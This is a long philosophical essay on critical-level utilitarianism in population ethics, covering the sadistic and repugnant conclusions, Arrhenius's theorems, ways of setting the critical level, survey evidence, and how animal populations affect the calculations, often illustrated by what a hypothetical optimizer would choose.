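Both results come from how the objective counts lives between zero and the critical level. If each one adds to the total, enough of them outweigh any excellent population, and if each one subtracts from it, enough of them rank below any given amount of suffering. A negative critical level can also rank suffering lives above good ones. With c at −10, a life at −5 contributes +5, so three such lives (+15) rank above one life at 1 (+11). The repugnant conclusion also returns, because every life above zero adds to the sum.

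Counting lives below zero as negative, lives between 0 and 10 as zero, and only the excess above 10 as positive would avoid both conclusions, but raising someone from 1 to 9 would then count for nothing. An optimizer following this rule wouldn't spend even a trivial amount of the resource to do it, although the person would be far better off and nobody else need be worse off. Replacing the single level with a range is meant to keep the neutrality without this indifference, by making the addition of a life within the range incomparable with adding nobody.

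Arrhenius's theorem extends the difficulty to any theory that ranks populations by welfare alone. He proves that such a theory must imply at least one of three unwelcome conclusions if it satisfies three conditions:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number of people who are worse off still.
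- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number n, adding n people with very high welfare and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding n + 1 people with very low positive welfare.

The unwelcome conclusions are the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion and an anti-egalitarian conclusion, which says that an equal population can be worse than an unequal population of the same size with lower total welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism satisfies all three conditions and avoids the repugnant and anti-egalitarian conclusions, so it must imply the sadistic conclusion. Total utilitarianism also satisfies the conditions but implies the repugnant conclusion instead.

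Some philosophers respond by accepting the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011) tries to rule out this response in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*. He proves a similar theorem that replaces the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker condition, which he finds more convincing.

### What giving up independence would achieve

Utility independence is a weaker axiom than existence independence. It lets the ranking depend on how many unaffected people there are but not on how well off they are. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given their basic axioms, no principle that satisfies even utility independence can avoid all three of negative critical levels, the repugnant conclusion, and the sadistic conclusion.

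Restricted critical-level utilitarianism shows what is possible without independence. It sorts populations into three bands by average welfare and ranks the populations within each band by a different rule. Above the critical level, it uses the ordinary critical-level sum. Between zero and the critical level, it uses average welfare, and at or below zero, it uses total welfare. Every population in a higher band ranks above every population in a lower one. Eight people at 2 are in the middle band and one person at −50 is in the bottom band, so the eight now rank higher.

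The drawback is that the ranking can depend on people nobody can affect. In the earlier example, a parent can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Blackorby and colleagues add Euclid, who is long dead, and set the critical level at 2. If Euclid had a lifetime welfare of 10, the restricted theory favours helping the disabled child, by 15 to 14. (The paper prints the second figure as 18, an arithmetical error.) If Euclid's welfare was −14, the averages fall below zero, and the theory favours having a second child. An optimizer using this theory would therefore need to know the welfare of people long dead before it could advise the parent.

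The restricted theory avoids the sadistic conclusion when we compare whole populations, but not in Arrhenius's original version, which concerns adding people to an existing population. Suppose there are ten people at welfare 80 and the critical level is 10. Adding one person at −50 leaves an average of about 68, and adding eight at 2 leaves an average of about 45. Both averages are above the critical level, so the restricted theory applies the ordinary critical-level sum. That sum is 640 with the sufferer and 636 with the eight, so the theory ranks adding the sufferer higher. It also ranks the first design higher in the power-source example.

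This agrees with a later theorem in the three economists' 2005 book, which Bossert and colleagues report. Under a mild regularity condition, every principle that ranks populations of equal size by total welfare leads to at least one of the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion about additions.

Independence also excludes a kind of sadism that other theories permit. Sakamoto proves that utility independence is equivalent to a requirement, suitably stated, that if one group would be better than another on its own, adding it to any population must also be better than adding the other. Average utilitarianism violates this requirement. It ranks a hundred people at 1 above one person at −1 when each group exists alone, but it ranks adding the hundred to ten people at 10 below adding the one. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the ranking of two groups never depends on who else exists.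 It ranks eight people at 2 below one at −50 whether the world is empty or crowded, so anyone who rejects that ranking has to object to how the theory values those lives.

### Is the conclusion acceptable?

Critical-level utilitarianism can rank a population of suffering people above a larger one in which everyone's welfare is positive but below the critical level. Blackorby and colleagues defend this ranking by starting with a population in which everyone's welfare is negative. Replacing them with equally many people at a low positive level, still below the critical level, counts as an improvement. Each further person added at that level counts as a loss, and eventually the losses exceed the improvement. For example, suppose the critical level is 10 and the original population is one person at −50. The theory sums each person's welfare minus the critical level, which gives −60. Replacing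 that person with someone at 2 raises the sum to −8, but each further person at 2 lowers it by 8, so eight people at 2 give −64. Blackorby and colleagues argue that if we already agree that adding these people makes things worse, we shouldn't be surprised that adding enough of them makes things very bad.

This argument correctly identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it. Someone who finds the sadistic conclusion absurd probably also denies that adding a person at welfare level 2 makes the world worse, when that person is glad to be alive and nobody is harmed. Even someone who accepts that it makes the world slightly worse might deny that such losses can add up to something as bad as a life of torment. The theory rules out this second view, because each additional person at that level makes the world worse by the same amount, however many there already are.

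Subramanian (2023), in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics*, argues that the objection to the sadistic conclusion gets much of its force from the wording. "People with positive welfare" sounds like a good thing to add, but the lives in question are close to the ones that make the repugnant conclusion repugnant. He says that someone who recoils from a huge population of barely worthwhile lives can hardly complain when a theory does not count adding such lives as an improvement. On his reading, the sadistic conclusion only ranks one bad outcome as less bad than another.

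He quotes an example from Stuart Armstrong's 2014 post defending the conclusion, *Embracing the sadistic conclusion*. Many people would think it bad to create a large permanent underclass whose lives are limited and miserable, though just worth living. If so, some other outcome must be less bad, and creating a single victim whose life falls just short of being worth living could be one. A commenter on the post objected that belonging to an underclass is itself harmful, so our reaction to the example may come from disliking that kind of society. A fairer test would use people at the same low welfare who live apart from anyone better off, and it is much less obvious that creating them would be bad.

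The victim in Armstrong's example is also only just below zero, so the example compares lives of almost equal quality. The theory ranks the lives the same way when the victim is at −50 or −1,000, if the other group is large enough. Someone could easily accept that one slightly bad life could be preferable to a great many slightly good ones, and still reject that ranking when the bad life is much worse.

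Subramanian proposes a compromise. He thinks the dilemma assumes two thresholds, a lower one above which a life is better than barely worth living and a higher one at which it is decent. For lives between them, we feel some distress at endorsing them and some at refusing to. He represents each distress by a curve and sets the critical level where their sum is smallest. If the thresholds are 4 and 16 and the curves are equally steep, the critical level is 10. Subramanian compares this to judging income distributions by both their average and their inequality, where a sensible person gives some weight to each and which one prevails depends on the facts of the case.

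That may be a reasonable way to choose a level, but the level is still positive, and eight people at 2 still rank below one at −50. The compromise determines which lives count against the world, and anyone who adopts it has to accept the sadistic rankings that follow.

He is more troubled by what he calls the despotism of the best-off. With a critical level of 10, one person at 1,000 contributes 990, while twelve people at 90 contribute 960. The theory therefore ranks adding the one person higher, although the twelve have more total welfare and each has an excellent life. This happens because the critical level is subtracted twelve times for the larger group and only once for the single person. An optimizer is more likely to act on this ranking than on the sadistic one, because both options here are better than adding nobody, which was the best choice in the sadistic case.

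Blackorby and colleagues also defend positive critical levels on the grounds that an agent chooses the best available option. They say the sadistic conclusion need not concern us if some option has average welfare above the critical level, because an agent following the theory will choose an option of that kind. This is true for comparisons between entire populations, one wholly miserable and the other wholly above neutrality, but it doesn't cover additions to a population that is already well off. In the power-source example, average welfare is close to 80 under every option, and the optimizer still chooses the design that produces 1,000 suffering children.

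The three economists would keep existence independence even if that meant accepting the sadistic conclusion, partly for a practical reason. Without independence, we would need to know how many people have ever lived, or how well their lives went, before ranking options that affect only the future. They suspect that decision makers, lacking this information, would have to act as if independence held anyway. This reason would not apply to an optimizer with complete information about everyone's welfare. The case for independence would then have to rest on the moral claim that the long dead are irrelevant to whether a child should be born.

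### Theories that change something else

A theory could give additional people less weight as the population grows, instead of subtracting a fixed level. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that rises with population but levels off, so that the theory behaves like total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. This avoids the repugnant conclusion, but Arrhenius shows that it implies the sadistic conclusion. His example starts with one person with welfare 100. With a particular choice of factor, adding one person at −1 gives a higher value (about 94) than adding two people at 1 (about 92).

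Bossert and colleagues prove that this failure is general. They consider every theory that ranks populations in which everyone has the same welfare a by f(n) × (a − γ), where n is the number of people, f is any positive function that never falls as n rises, and γ is a fixed reference level. Critical-level utilitarianism is the case where f(n) = n and γ is the critical level. Ng's theory sets γ to zero and uses an f that levels off as n rises.

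They add a condition called the limit property. If more and more people with the same welfare are added to any group, however unequal, the value of the whole must approach that of a population in which everyone has that welfare. Any theory in the family that meets this condition and avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one. If γ is positive, the sadistic conclusion arises from lives with welfare between zero and γ, as it does in critical-level utilitarianism. If γ is zero or negative and f levels off, adding many people of modest welfare can lower the population's value more than adding one sufferer.

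Some theories escape because they violate the limit property. Theodore Sider described one that gives full weight to the highest positive welfare, less to the next highest, and so on. Suppose each weight is half the one before. Two people at 10 then have a value of 10 + 5 = 15, while one person at 12 and another at 7 have a value of 12 + 3.5 = 15.5. The theory ranks the unequal pair higher even though their total welfare is lower. Arrhenius notes that Sider did not advocate it. Some theories that count only the worst-off person's welfare also escape, since adding people at a higher welfare never makes that person matter less. An optimizer with such an objective would ignore everyone else's welfare.

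Sakamoto claims in his title to avoid both conclusions without dropping standard axioms. He instead drops a condition about adding one person with zero welfare to a population whose members all have positive welfare. The condition requires that a large enough improvement in everyone else's lives would make up for the addition. His proposed theory adds a quantity based on total welfare, but with a ceiling, to the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, which he sets at zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below.

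Suppose the first quantity can never exceed 1. Ten billion people with welfare 80 have a value of about 81, because their geometric mean is 80 and the first quantity is close to 1. Any number of people with welfare 1 have a value of at most 2, so the theory avoids the repugnant conclusion. It also avoids the sadistic conclusion, because both quantities are always at least as high after adding people with positive welfare as after adding people with negative welfare.

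If one person with a neutral life is added to the ten billion, the geometric mean drops to zero and the value falls from about 81 to at most 1. No improvement in the other ten billion lives can make up for this. Sakamoto points out that one such person could ruin a "galactic utopia" of trillions, and he calls the result unacceptable.

The theory has a further problem in practice, because some people who have already lived surely had lives that were not worth living. They are part of every open option, so the geometric mean is zero for every option, and only the first quantity can distinguish between them. That quantity rises with total welfare (or with a total that gives extra weight to the badly off). An optimizer starting from our history would therefore rank its options much as a total utilitarian does, and would accept vast numbers of lives barely worth living in place of fewer excellent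 ones.

Sakamoto's other solution keeps the condition about neutral lives but gives up continuity. It ranks populations first by their lives at or below zero, and uses the positive lives only to break ties. An optimizer using it would reject any gain to people with good lives, however large, if it required adding one life at −0.001.

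## How is the critical level set?

The axioms behind the formula V = Σ (w − c) require only that c be constant, and avoiding the repugnant conclusion requires that it also be positive. Blackorby and colleagues suspect that in practice the decision that matters is which positive level to choose, rather than whether to use their theory or its restricted version. They don't recommend a level, and the levels of 2 and 30 in their examples are only illustrative.

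Most real decisions compare options with the same number of lives, and every critical level ranks those options the same way, so these decisions give no evidence about c. A country's tax system or hospital budgets may show how it weighs one person's welfare against another's, but not what critical level it would accept. That evidence has to come from judgements about adding lives, which few people have much practice making.

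### Testing a level against cases

The most direct method is to pick a trial level, imagine an enormous population living just above it, and compare that population with Parfit's ten billion excellent lives. If preferring the enormous population seems repugnant, we raise the level and try again. Someone who finds that preference repugnant when the lives are at 10.1, but acceptable when they are at 40.1, should set the level somewhere between 10 and 40. The method gives only a lower bound, because every higher level also passes.

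An upper bound has to come from lives that seem plainly worth adding, but one person's judgements may put the lower bound above the upper bound. Suppose a designer thinks that no number of lives at 20 could be better than ten billion at 80, and also that adding a contented person at 15 improves the world if it makes nobody else worse off. The first judgement requires a critical level of at least 20 and the second requires one below 15, so the designer has to give up one of these judgements.

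*Is the value of humanity increasing?* (Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonré, 2012) quotes several writers who describe a standard in words. John Stuart Mill thought it a crime against a child to create it without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". The philosopher Gregory Kavka considered it undesirable for people to live "restricted" lives, which significantly lack at least one of the main things that make human life valuable. The economists Alain Trannoy and John Weymark expect the critical level to be below average income in most societies, and probably below an absolute poverty line. By Kavka's standard, many lives that people value would make a population worse, while by Trannoy and Weymark's, some lives in poverty would make it better. Mill's standard has a further problem for an optimizer that shapes populations, because what is ordinary depends on the population the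 optimizer creates.

Our intuitions about such cases are also too coarse to set the critical level as precisely as the theory needs. Nobody can picture the difference between a life at welfare level 10 and one at 10.1, but if the critical level is 10, a large enough population at 10.1 ranks above Parfit's excellent population.

A designer might try to satisfy more intuitions by letting the critical level depend on how many people there are, starting at zero for a small population and rising later. Blackorby and colleagues test this on the parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. Suppose the critical level is zero for the first four people ever to live and 9 for everyone after them. If the only other person who ever lived is Euclid, the second child is the fourth person, and having that child is better by 12 to 11, leaving out Euclid's welfare. If we then discover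 that Euclid had an identical twin with the same welfare, the second child becomes the fifth person and has a critical level of 9, so helping the disabled child is better by 11 to 3.

Blackorby and colleagues also object that the designer would have to give moral significance to particular population sizes. They doubt that anyone could choose those sizes without considering how many people the universe can support, which would confuse what is good with what is possible.

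### Broome's argument for a single level

Many people would resist setting a critical level at all because they think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. The second half of this slogan is now known as the intuition of neutrality, a name that *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) credits to John Broome.

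In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome argues that the intuition that adding a person is neutral can't be right if "neutral" means "equally good". Suppose we can create nobody, create a person at welfare level 30, or create the same person at 60. If both ways of creating the person were exactly as good as creating nobody, they would be exactly as good as each other. But 60 is better for this person and worse for nobody. So there is at most one welfare level at which adding a person leaves the world equally good.

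Broome calls the critical level the neutral level for existence, and it need not be zero. His argument implies that a designer can't be indifferent to everything between 30 and 60, at least if "indifferent" means "equally good". It doesn't determine which level the designer should choose, and Broome himself regards the level as vague.

### Letting individuals choose

One proposal is to let each individual, rather than the designer, pick the critical level for their own life. This is attractive because nobody has to live under a standard that someone else imposed. The optimizer subtracts each individual's chosen level from their welfare. If everyone picks zero, the result is total utilitarianism. If everyone picks a level just below their own welfare, new happy lives add almost nothing and preventing suffering takes priority.

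It is hard to see why anyone would pick a level above zero, though. A woman with a welfare of 5 is glad to be alive, but if she picks a level of 10, she declares that her existence makes the world worse. A supporter of the proposal can answer that she might prefer a world without her if her existence required others to suffer, but the sum already subtracts their suffering, so she doesn't need to raise her level to account for it.

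Her choice also applies only to her own life. If she picks a high level because she finds the repugnant conclusion abhorrent, an enormous population of people who pick zero can still outrank any excellent population. And if someone picks a level above zero, a good life that falls below it counts as a loss, so the sadistic conclusion remains possible. Supporters reply that people could pick their levels after seeing the options, and would pick low ones whenever the alternative was to create someone miserable in their place. The optimizer would then have to predict what each possible person would pick for each set of options. Mice and infants can't pick a level, so somebody would have to pick one for them.

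Letting people choose their own critical levels is least suitable for an optimizer that decides who exists, because the optimizer also decides who chooses the levels. Someone with a welfare of 12 who picks a level of 10 contributes 2, while someone with a welfare of 5 who picks zero contributes 5 and probably needs fewer resources. The optimizer would therefore fill the world with undemanding beings who choose zero. It would behave like a total utilitarian, with the approval of everyone in the resulting population.

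### Levels implied by other theories

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that people who reject critical-level utilitarianism may end up following it anyway. When the background population (the lives that a choice doesn't affect) is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks the options as critical-level utilitarianism would, with the critical level equal to the background population's average welfare.

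1. Suppose the background contains n lives with an average welfare of b. An option adds k lives with a total welfare of T.
2. The average over everyone is (nb + T)/(n + k).
3. We can rewrite this as b + (T − kb)/(n + k). The numerator, T − kb, is the critical-level sum for the added lives, with b as the critical level.
4. If n is far larger than k in every option, n + k is almost the same for all of them. The option with the highest critical-level sum therefore has the highest average.

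Suppose we can add either one person at 80 or ten people at 20. With no background population, average utilitarianism prefers the one person. If the background has an average welfare of 10, the critical-level sums are 70 for the one person and 100 for the ten. Tarsney and Thomas give a formula for how large the background must be for the two theories to agree, which here is more than 20 lives. With 100 background lives, the overall average is 10.69 after adding the one person and 10.91 after adding the ten.

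The actual background population is far larger. About 10¹¹ humans have lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any one time and a tenth of them died each year. They estimate that 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived over the last 500 million years. They regard both figures as conservative.

If small animals make up most of the background, their welfare largely determines b. Tarsney and Thomas think that b would then be very close to zero because most of these animals live so briefly, and probably negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. In that case, an average utilitarian would in effect use a critical level slightly below zero. That would not help a designer who wants to avoid the repugnant conclusion, because avoiding it requires a positive level.

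The estimate could also be badly wrong. If one biosphere in a million produces a civilization that spreads to other stars, the members of such civilizations could greatly outnumber all wild animals. Their average welfare is unknown and might be very high or very low.

Other theories imply other critical levels, even with the same background population. The table applies Tarsney and Thomas's theorems to a large background population in which half the lives have welfare 0 and half have welfare 20.

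| Theory | Implied critical level |
|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 10 |
| Average welfare multiplied by a factor that levels off as the population grows | 10 |
| Total welfare, minus a quarter of the average gap between two people for each person alive | 2.5 |
| An average of the square roots of welfare, which favours the badly off | 5 |
| A weighted sum in which each person counts for a fixed fraction of the next worse-off person | 20 |

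In the last of these theories, adding a person who is not among the best off moves everyone better off to a position where their welfare counts for less. With a large enough background population, this loss exceeds whatever the newcomer's own welfare adds. Adding any number of excellent lives can make things worse merely because enough slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this the "Snobbish Conclusion" and say it "seems crazy to us".

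An average utilitarian who doesn't want extinct mice to influence decisions about the future could count only the lives in an agent's causal future. Tarsney and Thomas object that agents who all follow this rule can work against each other. In their example, one agent creates either a person at welfare level 0 who will be dead before a second agent acts, or a person at −1 who will live later. The second agent then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6.

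If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second agent ignores that person and chooses the one at 6. The first agent, who counts everyone, then gets an average of 3. If the first agent instead creates the person at −1, the second agent has to include that life in the average and chooses the three at 5, because 3.5 is better than 2.5. The first agent therefore creates the person at −1 to influence the second agent, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5. An optimizer that updated its causal future as time passed could conflict with itself in the same way, unless it could commit to a plan.

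The match between average and critical-level utilitarianism also weakens as an agent becomes more powerful, because less of the population is background. Tarsney and Thomas consider a future of 10¹⁷ people at a welfare of 2, which will exist only if the present generation of 10¹⁰ people, at a welfare of 1, gives up a gain. The background population has an average welfare of zero. With a critical level of zero, the future is worth giving up a total gain of up to 2 × 10¹⁷. Average utilitarianism gives almost the same figure if the background contains 10²⁰ lives, but only about 2 × 10¹³ if it contains 10¹³, and about 10¹⁰ if there is no background. They also cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilization that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives. An optimizer that created that many would add far more lives than the estimated number of past vertebrates on Earth.

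None of this gives a supporter of critical-level utilitarianism a reason to set c at the background average, because under existence independence, background lives should not affect the ranking. The result matters mainly to people who hold one of the other theories and want to know which critical level it already commits them to in practice.

### What income data can show

In *Is global social welfare increasing?*, Cockburn, Duclos and Zabsonre (2014) ask for which critical levels the world was better in 2005, when it had many more people, than in 1990. They measure living standards by yearly consumption per person, in dollars adjusted for price differences. The 2012 working paper describes the data, which cover 173 countries and rely on household surveys for the developing ones.

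In that version, the world's population grows from 5.03 billion in 1990 to 6.16 billion in 2005. To compare the two years, Cockburn and colleagues add 1.13 billion imaginary people to the 1990 population, all living at the critical level, which by definition doesn't change the population's value. The two populations are now the same size, so we can compare how many people in each fall below any income level. If 2005 has no more people below each level than the enlarged 1990 population, and fewer below some levels, then 2005 is better however much extra weight we give to the poor.

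The published article finds that 2005 was better on every such weighting if the critical level is at most $1,248 a year. For sub-Saharan Africa, the level can be at most $147. (The working paper gave $1,288 and $230.)

These figures mark where the answer to a historical question stops being certain. They depend on what happened to incomes, so they are not estimates of the critical level. In the working paper, 3.33 billion people lived on less than $1,288 in both years. Population growth would have raised that number by about 870 million, and growing inequality within countries by another 800 million, but rising incomes lowered it by 1.6 billion. If inequality within countries had not grown, the cut-off would have been higher, even though nobody's view about which lives are worth adding would have changed.

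A critical level above the cut-off means only that some way of weighting incomes ranks 1990 above 2005, not that the world got worse. According to the working paper's totals, the developing countries gained about 1 billion people and $3,440 billion in yearly income between 1990 and 2005. If we add up incomes without giving the poor extra weight, 2005 ranks higher for any critical level below about $3,400.

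The weight given to low incomes can reverse the ranking of two outcomes. In Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Mali, the proportion of people who were poor fell between 1990 and 2005, but the number of poor people rose. With a critical level of $650, 2005 ranks above 1990 if incomes are simply summed, but below it if low incomes get moderate extra weight.

Cockburn and colleagues compare their cut-offs with estimates of what people need to live. Two estimates of subsistence income are about $420 and $570–640. A third figure, about $486, comes from a study that used the income at which someone would be indifferent between being alive and dead. This neutral income is closer to an estimate of zero welfare than of the critical level, so a positive critical level would have to be higher. If we accept the $486 figure, the global improvement holds for critical levels up to about two and a half times the neutral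 income. In sub-Saharan Africa, the cut-off of $147 is well below the neutral income, so for every positive critical level some weighting ranks 1990 above 2005.

The method also applies the theory to the people alive in a given year rather than to whole lives. A designer who used a yearly income as the critical level would therefore give the optimizer an incentive to kill that a lifetime level avoids.

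### What people say about adding lives

Surveys give more direct evidence of people's views on adding lives. Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In two of them, participants judged it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones, contrary to the intuition of neutrality. If these participants have a critical level, it is below the welfare they imagined a happy person would have.

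In three other experiments, participants thought that a population needed more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. A positive critical level would explain this. If happy people are at 80, unhappy people at −80 and the critical level is 10, each happy person adds 70 and each unhappy person subtracts 90. But people who think that suffering matters more than happiness would give the same answer with a critical level of zero.

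*Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a more extreme finding by Caviola and colleagues that people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would create a new world. Suppose again that the lives are at 80 and −80. To explain the ratio by a critical level c alone, we need 100 × (80 − c) = 80 + c, which gives a level of about 78.4. Adding a life at 78 would then make the world worse, which hardly anyone believes. More plausibly, these people gave suffering much more weight than happiness. A better test of the critical level would leave out suffering and ask about adding someone whose life is only slightly good.

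Some answers don't fit any positive critical level. Participants preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average welfare, but a positive critical level always counts such additions as a loss. When the experimenters prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the better total welfare. It is therefore unclear whether a designer should use the immediate or the considered answers.

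Caviola and colleagues also describe earlier surveys by the economist Dean Spears. In one, 46% of participants thought that a larger population of people with excellent lives was better than a smaller one. Nearly every version of critical-level utilitarianism ranks the larger population higher, because it does so whenever the critical level is below "excellent", but more than half of the participants did not accept this ranking. In another survey, about a couple deciding whether to have a child, nearly 75% thought that both a future full of happiness and a future full of suffering were relevant to the decision, while only 15% thought that suffering alone was relevant.

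In a summary of two expert evaluations for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of research, Reinstein calls the work by Caviola and colleagues a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people think. Even a perfect survey would only tell the designer what people believe about adding lives. Those who think the public underrates barely good lives, as some defenders of the repugnant conclusion do, would see no reason to build that mistake into an optimizer.

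### A common zero and a common unit

Setting c at 10 is useful only if we can tell which lives have a welfare level of 10. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) assume that welfare is measurable on a ratio scale, which means that zero is fixed and only the size of the unit is conventional. An optimizer with a critical-level objective needs the unit and the zero point to be the same for everyone.

When the options all contain the same people, the optimizer needs only a common unit of welfare to rank them. Suppose our measurements of one woman's welfare are always 5 too high. If she exists in every option, every total is 5 too high and the ranking doesn't change, but if she exists in only one, only that option's total is too high. An error that would be harmless in health policy can therefore determine whether the optimizer creates someone.

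The optimizer doesn't need a zero point for welfare, because adding 5 to everyone's welfare and 5 to the critical level leaves every w − c the same. One benchmark life at the critical level would be enough if the optimizer could measure how far above or below it every other life is. But the designers need the zero point to tell whether the benchmark life is good for the person living it, and so whether they have chosen a positive or a negative critical level.

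Blackorby and colleagues define a neutral life as one that is exactly as good as a life without any experiences. This helps set a common zero for wellbeing, because a life without experiences is presumably the same for everyone, but it is hard to tell which ordinary lives are neutral. Asking people whether they want to go on living doesn't settle this question, since someone whose life has been bad on the whole may want to continue it because the years ahead look better. A common unit of wellbeing is even harder to set, because there is no obvious second benchmark that is equally good for everyone.

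Mistakes about where zero welfare lies matter most for lives near the critical level. If the critical level c is 10 and we have overestimated everyone's welfare by 3, a life we place at 80 really contributes 67 instead of 70, and is still well worth adding. A life we place at 12 seems to contribute 2 but really contributes −1. An optimizer that created a billion such lives would record a gain of 2 billion when it had caused a loss of 1 billion.

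## Do small animals and minimal minds fall below a level shared by all?

If animals have welfare, the large population in the repugnant conclusion could consist of animals instead of people. Total utilitarianism ranks a large enough population of slightly happy mice, or ants, above any given population of excellent human lives. Gary David O'Brien's *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2024) argues that this version is harder to dismiss than the human one, because we could bring something like it about.

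Total utilitarians have several replies in the human case. Michael Huemer argues that overcrowding would reduce welfare so much that the best human population would still be fairly well off. Torbjörn Tännsjö points out that the enormous population is imaginary. A government that tried to create it would also have to control people's reproduction, which would be wrong and would probably make them miserable. O'Brien thinks these replies are much weaker for animals. In 2017, fish farms alone raised between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans, and few people object to controlling how mice breed. He accepts that the world is unlikely to agree to such a project, but an optimizer that could decide who exists wouldn't need anyone's agreement.

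O'Brien imagines a "population engineer" who wants to get as much welfare as possible from limited resources. The engineer compares species by their efficiency of welfare production, the welfare a species yields per unit of resource. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams. Even if a person enjoys a meal 100 times as much as a mouse does, the same food produces six times as much pleasure when fed to mice. The engineer would therefore fill the world with contented domestic mice and keep only enough people or machines to look after them. O'Brien objects that this world would have no great music or philosophy, hardly any other species, and no wild animals.

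Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, extends the argument to insects. His title refers to the claim that we should sometimes create a large population of small animals instead of a small population of large ones, because the small animals would have more welfare in total. He thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory, but that in practice we know little about how to give insects good lives, and helping humanity survive may do more for all sentient beings in the long run.

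A positive critical level looks like a good answer to both. If a mouse's life can't reach the level, no number of mice can outrank a population of people. This works only if the same level, which we can call a shared level, applies to every being, whatever its species.

### The rule for choosing between kinds

When the optimizer could create only one kind of being, it chose the lives with the most welfare above the critical level per unit of resource. The same rule decides between kinds. Suppose that each life of a certain kind has a welfare of w and uses r units from birth to death, and that the shared level is c. Then R units of resource yield a total of

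V = R × (w − c)/r.

The optimizer therefore creates the kind with the highest (w − c)/r, as long as that figure is positive.

Let one unit of resource support one person for a year. A person who lives 80 years then uses 80 units, and we can keep their welfare at 80. Suppose a mouse lives two years, uses 0.01 units including its housing, and has a welfare of 0.2.

| Shared level | Person's contribution per unit | Mouse's contribution per unit | The optimizer creates |
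|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | mice |
| 0.15 | 0.998 | 5 | mice |
| 0.195 | 0.998 | 0.5 | people |
| 10 | 0.875 | −980 | people |

At a critical level of zero, mice yield 20 times as much value as people from the same resources. The optimizer switches to people at a level of about 0.19, just below the mouse's own welfare, because mice need so few resources that they yield more value than people even when their welfare is only slightly above the level. O'Brien's assumptions favor mice more. He supposes that they feel a quarter as intensely as we do and live a fortieth as long, giving them a lifetime welfare of 0.5. If we count only their food, mice then yield 150 times as much value as people at a level of zero, and the optimizer switches at about 0.497. In either case, a level below 1% of the welfare of a good human life is enough to exclude mice, but it would do very little to prevent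 the repugnant conclusion among people.

If all resources are interchangeable and each additional life of a given kind uses as much as the last, the optimizer devotes everything to the best-scoring kind, however small its lead, and leaves nothing for other species. An elephant's life might be far above the level, and the optimizer would still choose a person because the elephant eats more. O'Brien reaches a similar result by supposing instead that activities such as philosophy and listening to music make human lives far better than any animal's life. His engineer then turns wilderness into living space for people, and he finds this world seriously lacking too.

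In practice, resources are not fully interchangeable. If fresh water and land are both scarce, one kind may make better use of the water and another of the land. When the supply of each resource is fixed and each member of a kind uses the same amount however many there are, there is always a best population with no more kinds than there are scarce resources. Having several scarce resources might therefore save a few dozen species, but not millions.

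### Mice that live for a century

A shared level of 10 excludes mice with ordinary lifespans, but not mice that live much longer. The mouse in the table gains 0.1 units of welfare and uses 0.005 units of resource a year. Because the optimizer subtracts the level only once per life, a mouse that lived for a hundred years would reach 10, and every year after that would add to the sum.

At 106 years, the mouse has used 0.53 units of resource and contributes 0.6, or about 1.13 per unit. A person who gains one unit of welfare a year contributes less than 1 per unit, even if they live for ten thousand years. An optimizer that could extend lifespans would therefore spend its resources on long-lived mice rather than people.

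In *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, Lohmar (2025) mentions the possibility of a machine that keeps mice alive in extreme pleasure for hundreds of years, but sets it aside as unrealistic. That is reasonable when we are choosing which charity to support, but less so for an agent that can redesign animals and has a strong incentive to do so.

The yearly level of 0.125 considered earlier doesn't solve this, because O'Brien's mouse gains 0.25 a year, twice that level. If that mouse also uses 0.005 units a year, it contributes 25 per unit, compared with 0.875 for a person. The optimizer would therefore again favor mice, even with ordinary lifespans.

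### The sign is reversed

When the optimizer chooses a population from scratch, it can leave out any kind below the level. But the world already contains enormous numbers of small animals that are reproducing, and each one born below the level lowers the sum.

There may be as many as 20 quadrillion ants. If each ant's welfare is just above zero and c is 10, together they subtract about 2 × 10¹⁷. Eight billion good human lives add 70 each, or 5.6 × 10¹¹ in total. The ants subtract about 360,000 times as much as the people add.

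Preventing one ant's birth raises the sum by almost 10. Preventing eight raises it by more than creating a person with an excellent life, which adds 70. Preventing five adds more than saving a forty-year-old with forty good years ahead of her, which adds 40. Because ants breed everywhere, stopping them from breeding would be more urgent than almost anything else the optimizer could do.

Total utilitarianism gives large numbers of small animals more influence than most people would accept. A shared critical level was meant to prevent this, and it does stop the optimizer from creating more ants, but the ants still dominate the sum because their contribution is now a large negative. Williamson, whose argument O'Brien summarizes, thinks critical-level theories can't accommodate animals whether the level is shared or varies by species.

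Lowering the level doesn't help much. For 20 quadrillion ants to matter less than eight billion people at 80, the level has to be within about 0.00003 of an ant's welfare. If the gap is larger, the ants dominate the total, as a loss when the level is above their welfare and as a gain when it is below.

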